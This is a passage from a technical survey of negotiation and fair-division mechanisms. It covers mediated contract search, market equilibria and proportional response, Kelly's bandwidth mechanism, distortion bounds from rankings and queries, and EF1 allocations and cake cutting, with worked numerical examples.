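Two annealers do better than two hill-climbers, but each agent does better as a hill-climber whatever the other does. An annealer accepts almost any change at first, including those that help only its opponent. A hill-climber rejects such changes, so when the two negotiate, the contract moves towards the one the hill-climber prefers. The agents therefore face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each one's best strategy leaves both worse off than if both had annealed.

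An annealer could try to recognise a hill-climber by how often it rejects proposals, but this takes several hundred proposals, which is too late because the first 100 determine 40% to 60% of the final total utility. Starting at a lower temperature protects the annealer, but the total utility is then only slightly higher than with two hill-climbers.

Klein and colleagues therefore had the mediator take the risks instead. The agents still hill-climb, but the mediator sometimes continues from a contract they rejected, and does so less often over time. With plain yes-or-no votes, the results were well below what two annealers achieved. When each agent also marked its vote as strong or weak, and a strong yes could override a weak no, the total rose to about 99% of the maximum.

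Strong and weak votes reveal more than a preference order, because they show which gains and losses an agent considers large. A monotone transformation of an agent's utilities can therefore change the answer. The procedure also no longer guarantees that each accepted draft is better for everyone.

An agent can exploit this mediator by calling all its votes strong. In simulations, an agent that exaggerated this way got 0.93 of its maximum, while its truthful opponent got 0.66. Klein and colleagues solved this by preventing either agent from getting more than three overrides ahead of the other. The exaggerator then got 0.78 and the truthful agent 0.81, because the exaggerator used up its overrides on small gains. The limit worked against the forms of exaggeration they simulated, but they did not prove that honesty is always the best strategy.

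The agents must also trust the mediator, since it can ignore votes in a way that favours one side. In *Protocols for Negotiating Complex Contracts*, Klein, Faratin and colleagues (2003) raise this problem and describe a version without a mediator. The agents take turns proposing changes, and a dice roll that both can see determines whether they keep a change with a negative combined score. Each agent starts with two tokens and must give one to the other whenever it overrides a refusal. This version also reached about 99% of the maximum total utility. It needed about 200 proposals, compared with 2,500 in each run with the mediator, because the agents proposed changes they wanted instead of random ones.

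### Dividing a contract into groups of issues

Klein and colleagues' search usually finds a good contract but cannot guarantee a Pareto-optimal one. *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* describes a method that can guarantee Pareto optimality if most issues affect the value of only a few others.

A utility graph has a point for each issue and a line between any two issues whose values depend on each other. The mediator looks for a few linking issues whose removal would split the graph into separate groups. For each setting of the linking issues, it can then search each group separately. For example, suppose one linking issue connects a group of four issues with a group of three, and each issue has two options. Checking every contract takes 2⁸ = 256 evaluations, but searching the groups separately takes 2 × (2⁴ + 2³) = 48.

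The mediator can use value queries or comparison queries. With value queries, it asks for the numerical utility of each combination and finds the contract with the highest total. Maximizing the total is a natural goal in the paper's model, where one agent can pay the other, but it requires utilities in a common unit. With comparison queries, the mediator sorts the combinations in each group by each agent's preferences and discards any combination that is worse for both agents than another. It then combines the remaining pieces and compares the results. The mediator finds the Pareto optimal contracts this way but does not choose between them.

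The paper tests contracts with 50 issues and 50 dependencies. In scale-free graphs, a few issues have many connections and most have only one or two. In small-world graphs, most connections are between neighbouring issues.

| Type of graph | Average number of value queries | Linking issues |
|---|---|---|
| Scale-free | 60,669 | 2–4 |
| Small-world | 142,336 | 4–5 |
| Random | 806,912 | 8–10 |

Checking every contract would take about 10¹⁵ queries. In scale-free graphs with 20 to 100 issues, asking for comparisons took about 4 to 5.5 times as many queries as asking for numerical values. At that rate, the 50-issue contract would need roughly 240,000 to 330,000 comparisons. Only software agents could feasibly answer that many.

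The mediator must also know in advance which issues depend on each other. If every pair of issues interacts, as in Klein and colleagues' simulations, the mediator cannot split the graph into useful groups. The tests covered only two agents and issues with two options.

The paper suggests that scale-free contracts with thousands of issues are manageable, because only about 2.5% of the issues are linking issues. But the mediator has to try every combination of these. With 1,000 issues, 25 linking issues and 50 groups of 20, the paper's formula gives

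2²⁵ × 50 × 2²⁰ ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁵

queries. This is a tiny fraction of all possible contracts, but about as many as an exhaustive search needs for 50 issues, which the paper considers infeasible.

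## Allocating by prices and bids

When agents are dividing goods, a mediator can learn more from a purchase than from an accepted or rejected draft, because the agent picks its favourite out of all the bundles it can afford. The mediator gives every agent the same number of tokens, which have no use outside the division, and posts a price for each good. It raises the price of a good when the agents ask for more than there is and lowers it when they ask for less, a process economists call tâtonnement. The process ends at a market equilibrium, where every agent gets the best bundle it can afford and demand for every good with a positive price equals supply.

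Equal budgets make the result fair in two ways. No agent prefers another's bundle to its own, since it could have bought that bundle instead. Each agent also does at least as well as it would with an equal share of everything, since it could have bought that too.

Suppose there is one unit each of two goods. A has utility 3x₁ + x₂, B has utility x₁ + x₂, and each has one token to spend. If good 1 is priced at 0.9 and good 2 at 1.1, both agents spend their token on good 1, and each asks for 1.11 units. If the prices are swapped, A still buys good 1, but B switches to good 2 and asks for 1.11 units of it. When both prices are 1, A buys all of good 1, and B is indifferent between the goods. The market clears if B buys good 2, which gives A a utility of 3 and B a utility of 1.

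### The product of utilities

This division also maximizes the product of utilities. If A gets a share a of good 1 and B gets everything else, the product is 3a(2 − a), which peaks at 3 when a = 1. Also giving A some of good 2 would lower the product. The market outcome is therefore the Nash solution when both disagreement utilities are zero.

Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale proved this for linear utilities in a 1959 paper on betting. Eisenberg (1958), in *Aggregation of Utility Functions*, covers every concave, continuous utility that scales in proportion to the bundle, so that u(cx) = c·u(x). If agent i has a budget of eᵢ, the market outcome maximises

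Σᵢ eᵢ log uᵢ(xᵢ),

which is the logarithm of the product of utilities when every budget is 1.

To see why, let pⱼ be the rate at which this maximum rises with the supply of good j. At the maximum, every good j that agent i receives satisfies

eᵢ (∂uᵢ/∂xᵢⱼ) / uᵢ = pⱼ,

and for the other goods the left side is at most pⱼ. If the mediator charges pⱼ for good j, an extra token gives agent i the same utility whichever of its goods it buys, and no more if it buys another good. The agent therefore cannot gain by moving tokens between goods.

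We still need to check that the agent can afford its bundle. If we multiply the equation by xᵢⱼ and sum over the goods, the right side becomes the agent's total spending. On the left, Σⱼ xᵢⱼ(∂uᵢ/∂xᵢⱼ) equals uᵢ for any utility that scales with the bundle, so the agent spends exactly eᵢ. Only this step needs the scaling condition.

Eisenberg also proved that each agent's utility is the same at every equilibrium, although the prices and bundles may differ. *Matching Markets* (2021) explains that the prices are also unique when utilities are linear.

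### What purchases reveal about utility

Each agent's utilities affect its purchases only through its ranking of the bundles, so the market outcome is ordinal. Shapley's impossibility result for two agents does not apply because the outcome also depends on the quantities of the goods and the budgets.

If A's utility is √(3x₁ + x₂) instead, A still buys all of good 1 in the market, and the product of utilities is √3 ≈ 1.73. But the Nash solution now gives A only two thirds of good 1 and B everything else, which raises the product to about 1.89. The market would produce this outcome if A had half as many tokens as B.

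The two solutions therefore agree only when the utilities are the versions that scale with the bundle. *Market equilibria for homothetic, quasi-concave utilities and economies of scale in production* (Jain, Vazirani and Ye) shows how to construct such a version from an agent's ranking. The ranking must be homothetic, meaning that multiplying two bundles by the same number never changes which one the agent prefers. It must also meet some standard continuity and convexity conditions. The mediator picks a reference bundle and sets the utility of any bundle to the number of copies of the reference that the agent would find equally good. If the reference is one unit of good 2, a bundle with one unit of each good has utility 4 for A.

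This number is A's von Neumann-Morgenstern utility only if A is indifferent between half of any bundle and an even chance of the whole bundle. An agent with the square-root utility is risk-averse, and risk aversion lowers its share under the Nash solution but not in a market for riskless goods.

For other concave utilities, the Nash solution still has prices, which *Approximating Competitive Equilibrium by Nash Welfare* (2024) calls Gale prices. At these prices, each agent buys the bundle that maximises eᵢ log uᵢ minus the bundle's cost, and may leave some tokens unspent. With the square-root utility, A faces a price of 0.75 and spends only half a token on good 1. If leftover tokens were worthless, real buyers would spend them all, so the mediator could not reach this outcome by posting prices.

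### Proportional response

In the two-goods example, B's demand jumps from one good to the other when the prices cross, and at the equilibrium prices B doesn't care which good it buys. Bidding avoids this problem. In each round of a process called proportional response, the agents divide their tokens among the goods, and each agent gets a share of each good equal to its share of the bids on that good. In the next round, each agent bids on the goods in proportion to the utility it got from each.

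If both agents start by bidding 0.5 on each good, each gets half of both. Good 1 contributes 1.5 to A's utility and good 2 contributes 0.5, so A's next bids are 0.75 and 0.25. B's bids stay the same. A now gets 0.75/1.25 = 0.6 of good 1 and 0.25/0.75 = 0.33 of good 2. These contribute 1.8 and 0.33, so A's next bids are about 0.84 and 0.16.

| Updates | A's bids | B's bids | A's share of good 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
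| 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.84, 0.16 | 0.375, 0.625 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.06, 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.005, 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Limit | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |

A soon stops bidding on good 2, but B reduces its bid on good 1 slowly. Once A has moved all its tokens, if B bids b on good 1 in one round, it bids b/(1 + 2b) in the next. The reciprocal of B's bid therefore grows by 2 each round, so after t rounds the bid is roughly 1/(2t).

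*Proportional Dynamics in Linear Fisher Markets with Auto-bidding* (2024) describes the standard way to prove convergence for linear utilities. The proof measures the distance from equilibrium by

Σᵢⱼ b*ᵢⱼ ln(b*ᵢⱼ / bᵢⱼ),

where b*ᵢⱼ is agent i's equilibrium bid on good j. In the example, this distance falls from 1.39 to 0.98 and then to 0.64 over the first two updates.

Cheung, Cole and Tao (2025), in *Proportional Response Dynamics in Gross Substitutes Markets*, extend the rule to any differentiable utility. An agent with budget e bids

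bⱼ = e xⱼ(∂u/∂xⱼ) / Σₖ xₖ(∂u/∂xₖ)

on good j. A monotone transformation multiplies all the derivatives by the same factor, which cancels, so the bids are ordinal too. The agent bids as if the prices were those at which it would have chosen its current bundle. When A has half of each good, for example, these prices are 1.5 and 0.5.

Convergence results now cover many kinds of preferences. According to *Proportional Dynamics in Exchange Economies* (2019), Li Zhang proved convergence in 2011 for a family of utilities in which goods can replace one another. In *Dynamics of Distributed Updating in Fisher Markets*, Cheung, Cole and Tao (2018) studied a damped version for a wider family, ranging from perfect substitutes to goods useful only in fixed proportions. Between these extremes, the error shrinks by at least a constant factor per round. For the whole family, including the extremes, they proved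 a slower rate, of order 1/T after T rounds.

The 2025 paper does not require utilities to scale with the bundle. It assumes that utilities are strictly concave, that a higher price for one good never reduces demand for another, and that a larger budget never reduces demand for any good. Prices and bundles then converge to the market equilibrium, and the average price over T rounds converges at a rate of order 1/T. These utilities need not satisfy Eisenberg's condition, so the equilibrium the mediator reaches may not be a Nash solution.

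### Kelly's network mechanism

A network operator has to share capacity among users whose utilities it cannot see. Frank Kelly proposed a bidding mechanism for this in 1997. On a single link of capacity C, a user who pays wᵣ gets

dᵣ = C wᵣ / Σₛ wₛ.

In a larger network, each link has a price, and a user's rate is its payment divided by the total price of the links it uses. The mechanism's outcome depends on whether the payments are fixed.

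With fixed equal payments, the rates maximise the sum of their logarithms, Σᵣ log dᵣ. Kelly called this proportional fairness. It means that if the operator switches to any other feasible allocation, the users' percentage gains and losses add up to zero or less. Suppose two links each have capacity 1. One user needs both links, and each link also has one user who needs only that link. If everyone pays 1, each link's price is 1.5 per unit of rate, so the user who needs both links gets 1/3 and each of the others gets 2/3. This allocation is also the Nash solution if every user's utility is its rate and disagreement gives everyone nothing.

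Kelly's *Rate control in communication networks* describes algorithms that reach such allocations using congestion signals or explicit rates based on link prices, so the operator can spread the calculation across the network.

If users choose their own payments and value money outside the network, a user who takes the price μ as given chooses its payment wᵣ to maximise Uᵣ(wᵣ/μ) − wᵣ, where Uᵣ is its utility measured in money. Every user with a positive rate then has a marginal utility of μ. Moving capacity from one user to another cannot raise the sum of utilities, so the mechanism maximises that sum.

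Suppose two users share a link of capacity 1, and user 1 values each unit at 1 while user 2 values each unit at 0.5. Equal fixed payments give each user half the link, for a total utility of 0.75. If the users choose their own payments, the price is 1 and user 1 gets the whole link, for a total of 1. If user 2's values were four times as large, user 2 would get the whole link instead. Letting users choose their payments therefore makes the allocation depend on comparing units of utility between agents, which the Nash solution avoids. A user with more money to spare may also be willing to pay more for the same need.

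### Bidders who anticipate prices

With only a few users, each one can notice that a higher bid raises the price. Johari and Tsitsiklis (2004), in *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game*, show that each user who gets some capacity then bids until

Uᵣ′(dᵣ)(1 − dᵣ/C) = μ.

The extra factor makes large users bid less aggressively. In the example, user 1 now gets 2/3 of the link and user 2 gets 1/3, so total utility falls from 1 to 5/6.

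Johari and Tsitsiklis prove that users with concave, increasing and non-negative utilities always achieve at least three quarters of the maximum total. They first show that linear utilities are the worst case. Suppose that user 1 values each unit at 1 and gets a share d, and that many small users share the rest. Each small user has almost no effect on the price, so it must value a unit at the price, which is 1 − d. Total utility is therefore

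d + (1 − d)²,

which is smallest at d = 1/2, where it equals 3/4.

The same bound holds for networks in which users bid separately on each link, but an equilibrium may not exist. If every user needs two links and one has more capacity than the other, some user can always lower its bid on the larger link without losing speed. But if all the bids on that link fall to zero, nobody gets any capacity there. Johari and Tsitsiklis solve this by letting users request free capacity on links for which no one else pays.

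When agents bid with fixed budgets of tokens that have no value outside the mechanism, the natural benchmark is the Nash solution. *Nash Social Welfare Approximation for Strategic Agents* (Brânzei, Gkatzelis and Mehta, 2016) studies this case and calls the mechanism "trading post". It divides the goods by the same rule as proportional response, but each agent now chooses its bids strategically.

In the two-goods example, neither agent wants to change its bids when A bids about (0.77, 0.23) and B bids about (0.52, 0.48).

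| Outcome | A's utility | B's utility | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market equilibrium | 3.00 | 1.00 | 1.73 |
| Strategic bids | 2.11 | 1.08 | 1.51 |

B gains a little by bidding on the good that A wants, but A loses much more. The result is not Pareto optimal, because A holds about a third of a unit of good 2 and could exchange it for the same amount of good 1 without hurting B.

Brânzei and colleagues prove that if utilities are concave and at least two agents want each good, the geometric mean of the utilities at any equilibrium is at least half its maximum. This does not guarantee each agent half of its Nash utility. But if budgets are equal and utilities are concave and strictly increasing, each of n agents gets at least 1/n of the utility it would get from all the goods together. In the example, these minimums are 2 for A and 1 for B.

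The worst case they found reduces the geometric mean by a factor of about 1.445. In that case, about 37% of the agents each want only one good. The others can buy their favourite goods for almost nothing, so they spend most of their tokens on the goods that the first group needs. As the number of agents grows, each member of the first group ends up with about 37% of its good instead of all of it.

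Trading posts do much better when each agent needs goods in fixed proportions, as a computing task needs processor time and memory. With a small minimum bid for each good, every equilibrium comes as close to the Nash solution as the mediator likes. Without the minimum, agents would keep reducing their bids on any good whose equilibrium price is zero, and no equilibrium would exist. A mechanism that computes the market outcome from reported utilities can lose a factor of n for such preferences.

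### Indivisible goods and shared outcomes

Prices may fail to clear the market when goods are indivisible. If A and B each have one token and both want a single painting, both can afford it at any price up to 1, and neither can at a higher price. If A had 1.01 tokens instead, a price of 1.005 would clear the market, but a tiny difference in budgets would then decide who gets the painting.

A shared outcome causes a different problem, because the agents cannot buy separate amounts. Suppose A and B have a fund of 2 to spend on a park and a library, which each cost 1 per unit. A's utility is 3x₁ + x₂ and B's is x₁ + 3x₂, where x₁ is the size of the park and x₂ is the size of the library. The product of utilities is largest at one unit of each. If both agents paid the same prices, A would ask for only a park and B for only a library.

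Jain and colleagues show that goods that several people can use at once require personal prices. Here A would pay 0.75 per unit of park and 0.25 per unit of library, and B the reverse. The two prices for each project add up to its cost. At these prices, one unit of each project is among the best outcomes that either agent can afford with a budget of 1. The prices and the outcome together form a Lindahl equilibrium. *Fisher Meets Lindahl* (2025) shows a correspondence between such equilibria and ordinary markets, so a mediator can use a form of proportional response for shared outcomes. But each agent's price depends on its own tastes, so an agent who seems less interested in the park pays less for it.

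### Agents who already own something

Equal budgets do not reflect what the agents own before the negotiation. Suppose that in the two-goods example A owns 40% of each good and B owns 60%, so their disagreement utilities are 1.6 and 1.2. The market with equal budgets gives B a utility of only 1, so B would refuse to take part.

The mediator could instead give each agent tokens in proportion to the value of its goods, 0.8 for A and 1.2 for B. At prices of 1, A buys 0.8 units of good 1 and its utility rises to 2.4. B gets the rest, which it values at 1.2, so it gains nothing. Under the Nash solution, A gets two thirds of good 1 and B gets everything else, and both gain, with utilities of 2 for A and 1.33 for B.

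Vijay Vazirani introduced this version of the problem in *Rational Convex Programs, Their Feasibility, and the Arrow-Debreu Nash Bargaining Game* (2010). As *Concave Generalized Flows with Applications to Market Equilibria* (2011) explains, the solution maximises

Σᵢ log(uᵢ − cᵢ),

where cᵢ is agent i's utility from its own goods. Repeating the earlier calculation shows that each agent's spending must now equal uᵢ/(uᵢ − cᵢ), which is 5 for A and 10 for B. A market with twice as many tokens for B as for A would therefore reach the Nash solution, but the mediator would need to know the agents' final gains before it could set the budgets.

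## Approximate fairness from rankings and a few numerical questions

Many mediators hand out separate items, such as paintings or work shifts, or choose from a finite list of options. These outcomes have no small steps between them, so the mediator cannot ask agents which direction they prefer, and prices may fail to clear the market. The mediator can still ask each agent for a ranking.

Suppose agents A and B must each receive one of two items. A values them at 0.99 and 0.01, and B values them at 0.51 and 0.49. If A gets the first item, the product of utilities is 0.485. If B gets it, the product is 0.0051. Both agents rank the items the same way and both allocations are Pareto optimal, so the mediator cannot use the rankings or efficiency to choose between them.

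Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the agents' utilities, here about 0.70 for the first allocation and 0.07 for the second. If disagreement gives everyone a utility of zero, the outcome with the highest Nash welfare is the Nash solution. A rule's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable value to the value the rule obtains, over all utilities that fit the agents' answers. A wrong guess in the example gives a ratio of 9.8. If A's values were 1 and 0, a wrong guess would give a Nash welfare of zero, so any deterministic rule that uses only these rankings has unbounded distortion.

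One numerical question to each agent solves the problem. If each agent's values add up to 1, the mediator asks what the first item is worth and gives it to the agent with the higher answer. If the values have no common total, the mediator can instead ask what chance of winning the first item in a lottery, with nothing otherwise, is as good as getting the second item for sure. A answers about 1% and B about 96%, so A should get the first item.

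A mediator who cannot ask any numerical questions can toss a coin. Each agent then has an expected utility of 0.5, so the Nash welfare is 0.5 and the ratio is only 1.39. But this ratio uses expected utilities before the toss, and half the time A still ends up with an item worth 0.01.

### Lotteries over a list of options

In *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting*, Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues (2022) study how well such lotteries can do with any number of agents and m options. Utilities can be any non-negative numbers, and the mediator sees only the agents' rankings of the options. The lottery's probabilities can also be read as shares of a budget. With two options, the best possible distortion of Nash welfare is √2, or about 1.41.

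For longer lists, they use a measure based on Kelly's proportional fairness. For a lottery x, it is the largest value, over all options a, of

(1/n) Σᵢ uᵢ(a)/uᵢ(x).

This is the average factor by which the agents' utilities would change if the mediator replaced the lottery with option a. It equals 1 at the Nash optimum. A geometric mean never exceeds an ordinary average, so the measure also limits how far the lottery's Nash welfare can fall below the optimum.

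The mediator can calculate the worst case from the rankings. Let pᵢ(a) be the probability that the lottery picks a or something agent i ranks above a. The agent likes those options at least as much as a, so uᵢ(x) is at least pᵢ(a)uᵢ(a), and the agent's ratio is at most 1/pᵢ(a). The ratio reaches this limit if the agent likes all those options equally and gets zero utility from the rest.

For example, suppose three agents rank options P, Q and R as P > Q > R, Q > P > R and P > R > Q. If the lottery gives P a probability of 1/2 and the others 1/4 each, the three agents' ratios for option Q are at most 4/3, 4 and 1, which average 2.11. The best lottery gives P about 58.6%, Q 41.4% and R nothing, which reduces the worst-case average to 1.47.

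Ebadian and colleagues prove that some lottery always achieves a value of at most 2(1 + ln 2m). They first imagine an opponent who draws the option a from known probabilities z. The mediator can respond by using z half the time and choosing uniformly the other half. If Tⱼ is the total probability of an agent's top j options under this response, the agent's expected ratio is at most

2 Σⱼ (Tⱼ − Tⱼ₋₁)/Tⱼ ≤ 2(1 + ln(1/T₁)) ≤ 2(1 + ln 2m).

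The last step holds because every option has a probability of at least 1/(2m). By von Neumann's minimax theorem, a single lottery then does as well against every option, so the mediator doesn't need to know z. The mediator can find this lottery by standard convex optimisation.

No rule based on rankings can guarantee a distortion of Nash welfare below ½ log₂ m. Suppose eight agents have different favourites, but pairs of agents share a second choice, groups of four share a third, and all eight share a fourth. If the agents value only their favourites, the lottery should spread its probability over those eight options. If they value their top four options equally, it should always pick the shared fourth choice. The rankings are identical in both cases, so the rule must use the same lottery for both, and no lottery is best in both.

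For 100 options, the two bounds are 3.3 and 12.6. The bounds therefore get worse slowly as the number of options grows, but a factor of 12.6 is still a weak guarantee. The sum of utilities is harder to approximate. Its best distortion is of order √m even if each agent's utilities add up to 1, and of order m if the agents can use any units.

### Adding numerical questions

*A Few Queries Go a Long Way* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, 2020) studies how to assign n items to n agents, one each, to maximise the sum of the agents' values. The mediator knows how each agent ranks the items and can also ask agents how much they value individual items. The values can be any non-negative numbers in a common unit.

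The simplest useful version of their algorithm has one threshold per agent:

1. Ask each agent for the value of its favourite item, v*.
2. Search down its ranking, by repeated halving, for the last item worth at least v*/√n.
3. Record v* for the favourite, v*/√n for the other items down to that point, and zero for the rest.
4. Choose the allocation with the largest sum of recorded values.

Suppose four agents all rank four items W > X > Y > Z. With n = 4, the threshold is half the value of the favourite.

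| Agent | True values of W, X, Y, Z | Recorded values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100, 90, 20, 10 | 100, 50, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 80, 30, 20, 10 | 80, 0, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 60, 50, 40, 5 | 60, 30, 30, 0 |
| 4 | 40, 35, 30, 25 | 40, 20, 20, 20 |

The mediator first asks agent 1 about W, then about Y, which is below 50, and then about X, which is above 50. The largest recorded sum is 180, when agent 1 gets X, agent 2 gets W, agent 3 gets Y and agent 4 gets Z. This allocation's true sum is 235, the highest possible. If the mediator had given W to agent 1, who values it most, the sum could have been at most 195.

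In general, the chosen sum is at least 1/(2√n) of the best one. In the best allocation, the items above the threshold are worth at most √n times their recorded values, so together they are worth at most √n times the chosen sum. The items below it are worth less than v*/√n each, and there are at most n of them, so their total is at most √n times the largest v*. The chosen sum is at least the largest v*, because the algorithm could have given the agent with that value its favourite item. Adding the two bounds shows that the best sum is at most 2√n times the chosen one.

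With λ thresholds, each lower than the last by a factor of n^(1/(λ+1)), the algorithm makes at most 1 + λ + λ log₂ n queries per agent and has a distortion of at most 2n^(1/(λ+1)). The table shows the results for 1,024 agents and 1,024 items.

| Thresholds | Queries per agent | Maximum distortion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 64 |
| 3 | 34 | 11.3 |
| 9 | 100 | 4 |

Asking for every value would take 1,024 queries per agent. With k queries, no deterministic algorithm can achieve a distortion below the order of n^(1/k)/k, so a constant distortion requires almost log n queries. *Don't Roll the Dice, Ask Twice* (2022) notes that with a single query, the distortion grows at least linearly in n. If each agent's values add up to 1, two queries reduce the distortion to the order of n^(2/3)√(log n).

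These guarantees do not carry over to Nash welfare. If two agents each recorded zero for everything except W, every allocation would have a recorded product of zero, and the mediator could not choose between them. More thresholds would help, but no fixed number is always enough because values can be arbitrarily small. Maximizing the sum can also conflict with maximizing the product when the mediator knows every value. If A values two items at 10 and 9 and B values them at 0.9 and 0.1, giving A the first item and B the second produces a higher sum than the reverse (10.1 compared with 9.9) but a lower product (1 compared with 8.1).

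Extra structure can reduce the number of questions. A matching between two sides, such as students and schools, is stable if no two parties would both rather have each other than their assigned partners. According to *The Distortion of Stable Matching* (2026), the mediator can get at least half the total value of the best stable matching with one value query per agent. Any better guarantee takes at least on the order of log n queries per agent. But in some cases even the best stable matching has a far lower total value than the best unstable one.

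### Fairness up to one item

A mediator can also try to guarantee a fairness property without approximating any measure of welfare. An allocation is envy-free if no agent prefers another's bundle to its own. Envy-freeness is impossible when two agents want a single painting. Envy-freeness up to one item (EF1) requires only that, if one agent envies another, removing one item from the other's bundle would end the envy.

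Rankings of the items are enough to guarantee EF1 if each agent's value for a bundle is the sum of its values for the items in it. In a procedure called round-robin, the agents take turns picking their favourite remaining item. Each agent likes its first pick at least as much as any other agent's second pick, its second at least as much as the other's third, and so on. Any envy therefore disappears when the other agent's first pick is removed.

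An EF1 allocation can be very poor. Suppose A values four items at 30, 28, 22 and 20, and B values them at 90, 5, 3 and 2. If they take turns picking and A goes first, A gets the first and third items, worth 52 to A, and B gets the others, worth 7 to B. Both would gain if A traded the first item for B's two, since A would then have 70 and B 90. The next table compares this with two other outcomes.

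| Outcome | EF1 | Pareto optimal | Nash welfare as share of best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two items, B gets the first | yes | yes | 10% |
| Four items, round-robin | yes | no | 24% |
| Four items, A gets everything | no | yes | 0% |

*Fair and Efficient Resource Allocation with Partial Information* (Halpern and Shah, 2021) measures how much requiring EF1 increases distortion when the goal is to maximise the sum of values and each agent's values add up to 1. Without a fairness requirement, the best distortion from rankings is n, and the mediator achieves it by giving everything to one agent. That agent gets a value of 1, while the best possible sum is at most n. If the outcome must be EF1, the best distortion is of order n² for deterministic rules and n for randomised ones. Random picking orders therefore achieve EF1 while increasing distortion by at most a constant factor, but only because distortion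 is already so high without the fairness requirement.

Halpern and Shah also show that if n divides the number of items m, the mediator needs each agent to rank its top m − n items. Ten siblings who inherit 1,400 items would each have to rank 1,390 of them.

Stronger fairness properties require numerical information about utilities. One example is envy-freeness up to any item (EFX), which requires that no agent envy another after any single item is removed from the other's bundle. Filos-Ratsikas, Kalantzis and Voudouris (2026) prove in *Approximate-EFX Allocations with Ordinal and Limited Cardinal Information* that, with n agents and m items, rankings alone guarantee only a fraction 1/(m − n) of this standard. With two agents and 12 items, an agent may value its own bundle at only a tenth of the other's after an item is removed. About n + log² m value queries per agent, ignoring constants,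 raise the guarantee to a constant fraction, and almost log m queries are necessary to achieve this.

### Comparing bundles

The mediator can avoid both long rankings and numbers by asking an agent which of two bundles it prefers. *Fair Division of Indivisible Goods with Comparison-Based Queries* (Bu, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced this model for indivisible goods. With two agents, the mediator needs only a few questions to find an EF1 allocation.

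The mediator puts the items in a row and uses binary search to find the first item for which agent 1 values the items up to and including it at least as much as the items after it. The mediator then asks agent 1 whether it prefers the items before this one or the items after it, and adds the item to the other side. Agent 2 takes the bundle it prefers, and agent 1 gets the other.

Suppose agent 1's values are 5, 1, 3, 2, 6, 1, 2 and 4. The first four items are worth 11 and the last four 13, so the fifth item, worth 6, is the turning point. Without it, the sides are worth 11 and 7. The mediator adds it to the right side. Agent 2 chooses first, so it never envies agent 1. If agent 2 takes the right side, agent 1 envies it, but removing the fifth item ends the envy. The procedure takes five comparisons for eight items and about 12 for 1,000.

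Bu and colleagues extended the logarithmic bound to three agents. *Logarithmic Comparison-Query Complexity for EF1 Allocations* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, November 2026) extended it to any fixed number of agents. Its algorithm finds an EF1 allocation with on the order of n⁸ log m comparisons. It works for both goods and chores, provided that each agent's values or costs are non-negative and add up across items. For a fixed number of agents, this matches a known lower bound of order log m.

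For chores, where EF1 means removing one chore from the envious agent's own bundle, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Set aside the chores that are very costly to some agent. Their number has a limit that does not depend on m.
2. Divide the rest into n − 1 bundles that are nearly balanced for every agent, and start an empty nth bundle.
3. Move chores from the ends of the other bundles into the nth until no agent likes it best. A theorem from topology guarantees a turning point at which the other bundles can go to any n − 1 of the agents, and one of the two divisions on either side of it is EF1.
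4. Find this point by eliminating at least a quarter of the remaining candidates in each round.
5. Add the costly chores back one at a time, exchanging bundles where necessary to preserve EF1.

The factor n⁸ makes this mainly a theoretical advance. An older method, which adds items one at a time, needs on the order of n²m comparisons. Ignoring constants, the new algorithm needs fewer only if m/log₂ m exceeds n⁶, which for four agents means more than about 65,000 items. In the real 1,400-item inheritance case that Lin and colleagues cite as motivation, n²m is 140,000 and n⁸ log₂ m is about a billion.

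The mediator also cannot check some fairness properties using comparisons alone. Suppose three agents all value three items at 0, x and 1, with x between 0 and 1. An agent who receives only the second item gets its 1/3 share of the total value only if x is at least 1/2, but every comparison between bundles has the same answer whatever x is. Bu and colleagues can still find an allocation in which every agent would have at least its 1/n share if it received one more item. Lin and colleagues show that checking whether a given allocation is EF1 can take a number of comparisons proportional to m, although finding an EF1 allocation takes far fewer.

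Bundle comparisons also improve the guarantee on an agent's maximin share, which is the most it could secure by dividing the items into n bundles and receiving the worst one. With ten agents, Halpern and Shah's rule based on item rankings guarantees 17% of this share, and no such rule can guarantee more than about 34%. Bu and colleagues' method guarantees 50% with on the order of n⁴ log m bundle comparisons. For chores, *Comparison-Based Fair Division of Indivisible Chores* (2026) obtains a distortion of at most 13/11 for the corresponding share of costs.

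### Unequal entitlements

Dividing a cake or a plot of land avoids the problem of indivisible items, but meeting an exact fairness target can still require many questions. *Dividing a Cake for the Irrationally Entitled* (Brandl and Mackenzie, 2026) considers agents with unequal entitlements who answer honestly. The mediator can ask an agent to cut off a piece of a given value or to appraise a piece. Each agent must receive a share it values at no less than its entitlement.

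Two agents with equal entitlements can use cut-and-choose. Suppose instead that a will gives a child about 61.8% of a plot and a grandchild 38.2%. The child marks a piece that he values at exactly his share. If the grandchild values the rest at 38.2% or more, the child keeps the marked piece and the grandchild takes the rest. If not, swapping the pieces does not help, because the child values the rest at only 38.2%, so the mediator has to ask for further cuts.

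Let c be the least common denominator of the entitlements. Brandl and Mackenzie prove that, for a fixed number n of agents, the worst-case number of questions grows at least as fast as log log c. An existing method by Cseh and Fleiner needs at most 2(n − 1)⌈log₂ c⌉ questions. If an entitlement is irrational, c is infinite, and the mediator can always finish but cannot bound the number of questions in advance. The exact share in the will is (√5 − 1)/2, which is irrational, so this two-person division has no such bound. By contrast, an envy-free division of a cake among a million people with equal entitlements does have a bound, though it may be astronomically large.

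Rounding the shares slightly removes the difficulty. If the heirs accept 61.8% as the exact share, the entitlements are 309/500 and 191/500, and 18 questions are enough. Rounding to 61.8034% instead raises that number to only 38.

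## Agents who misreport their preferences

An agent can mislead the mediator by distorting its utility numbers or by claiming to want an outcome it does not want. Distorted numbers do not affect DiBS as long as the agent's ranking of outcomes stays the same, but an agent can easily manipulate DiBS by falsely reporting its favourite outcome.

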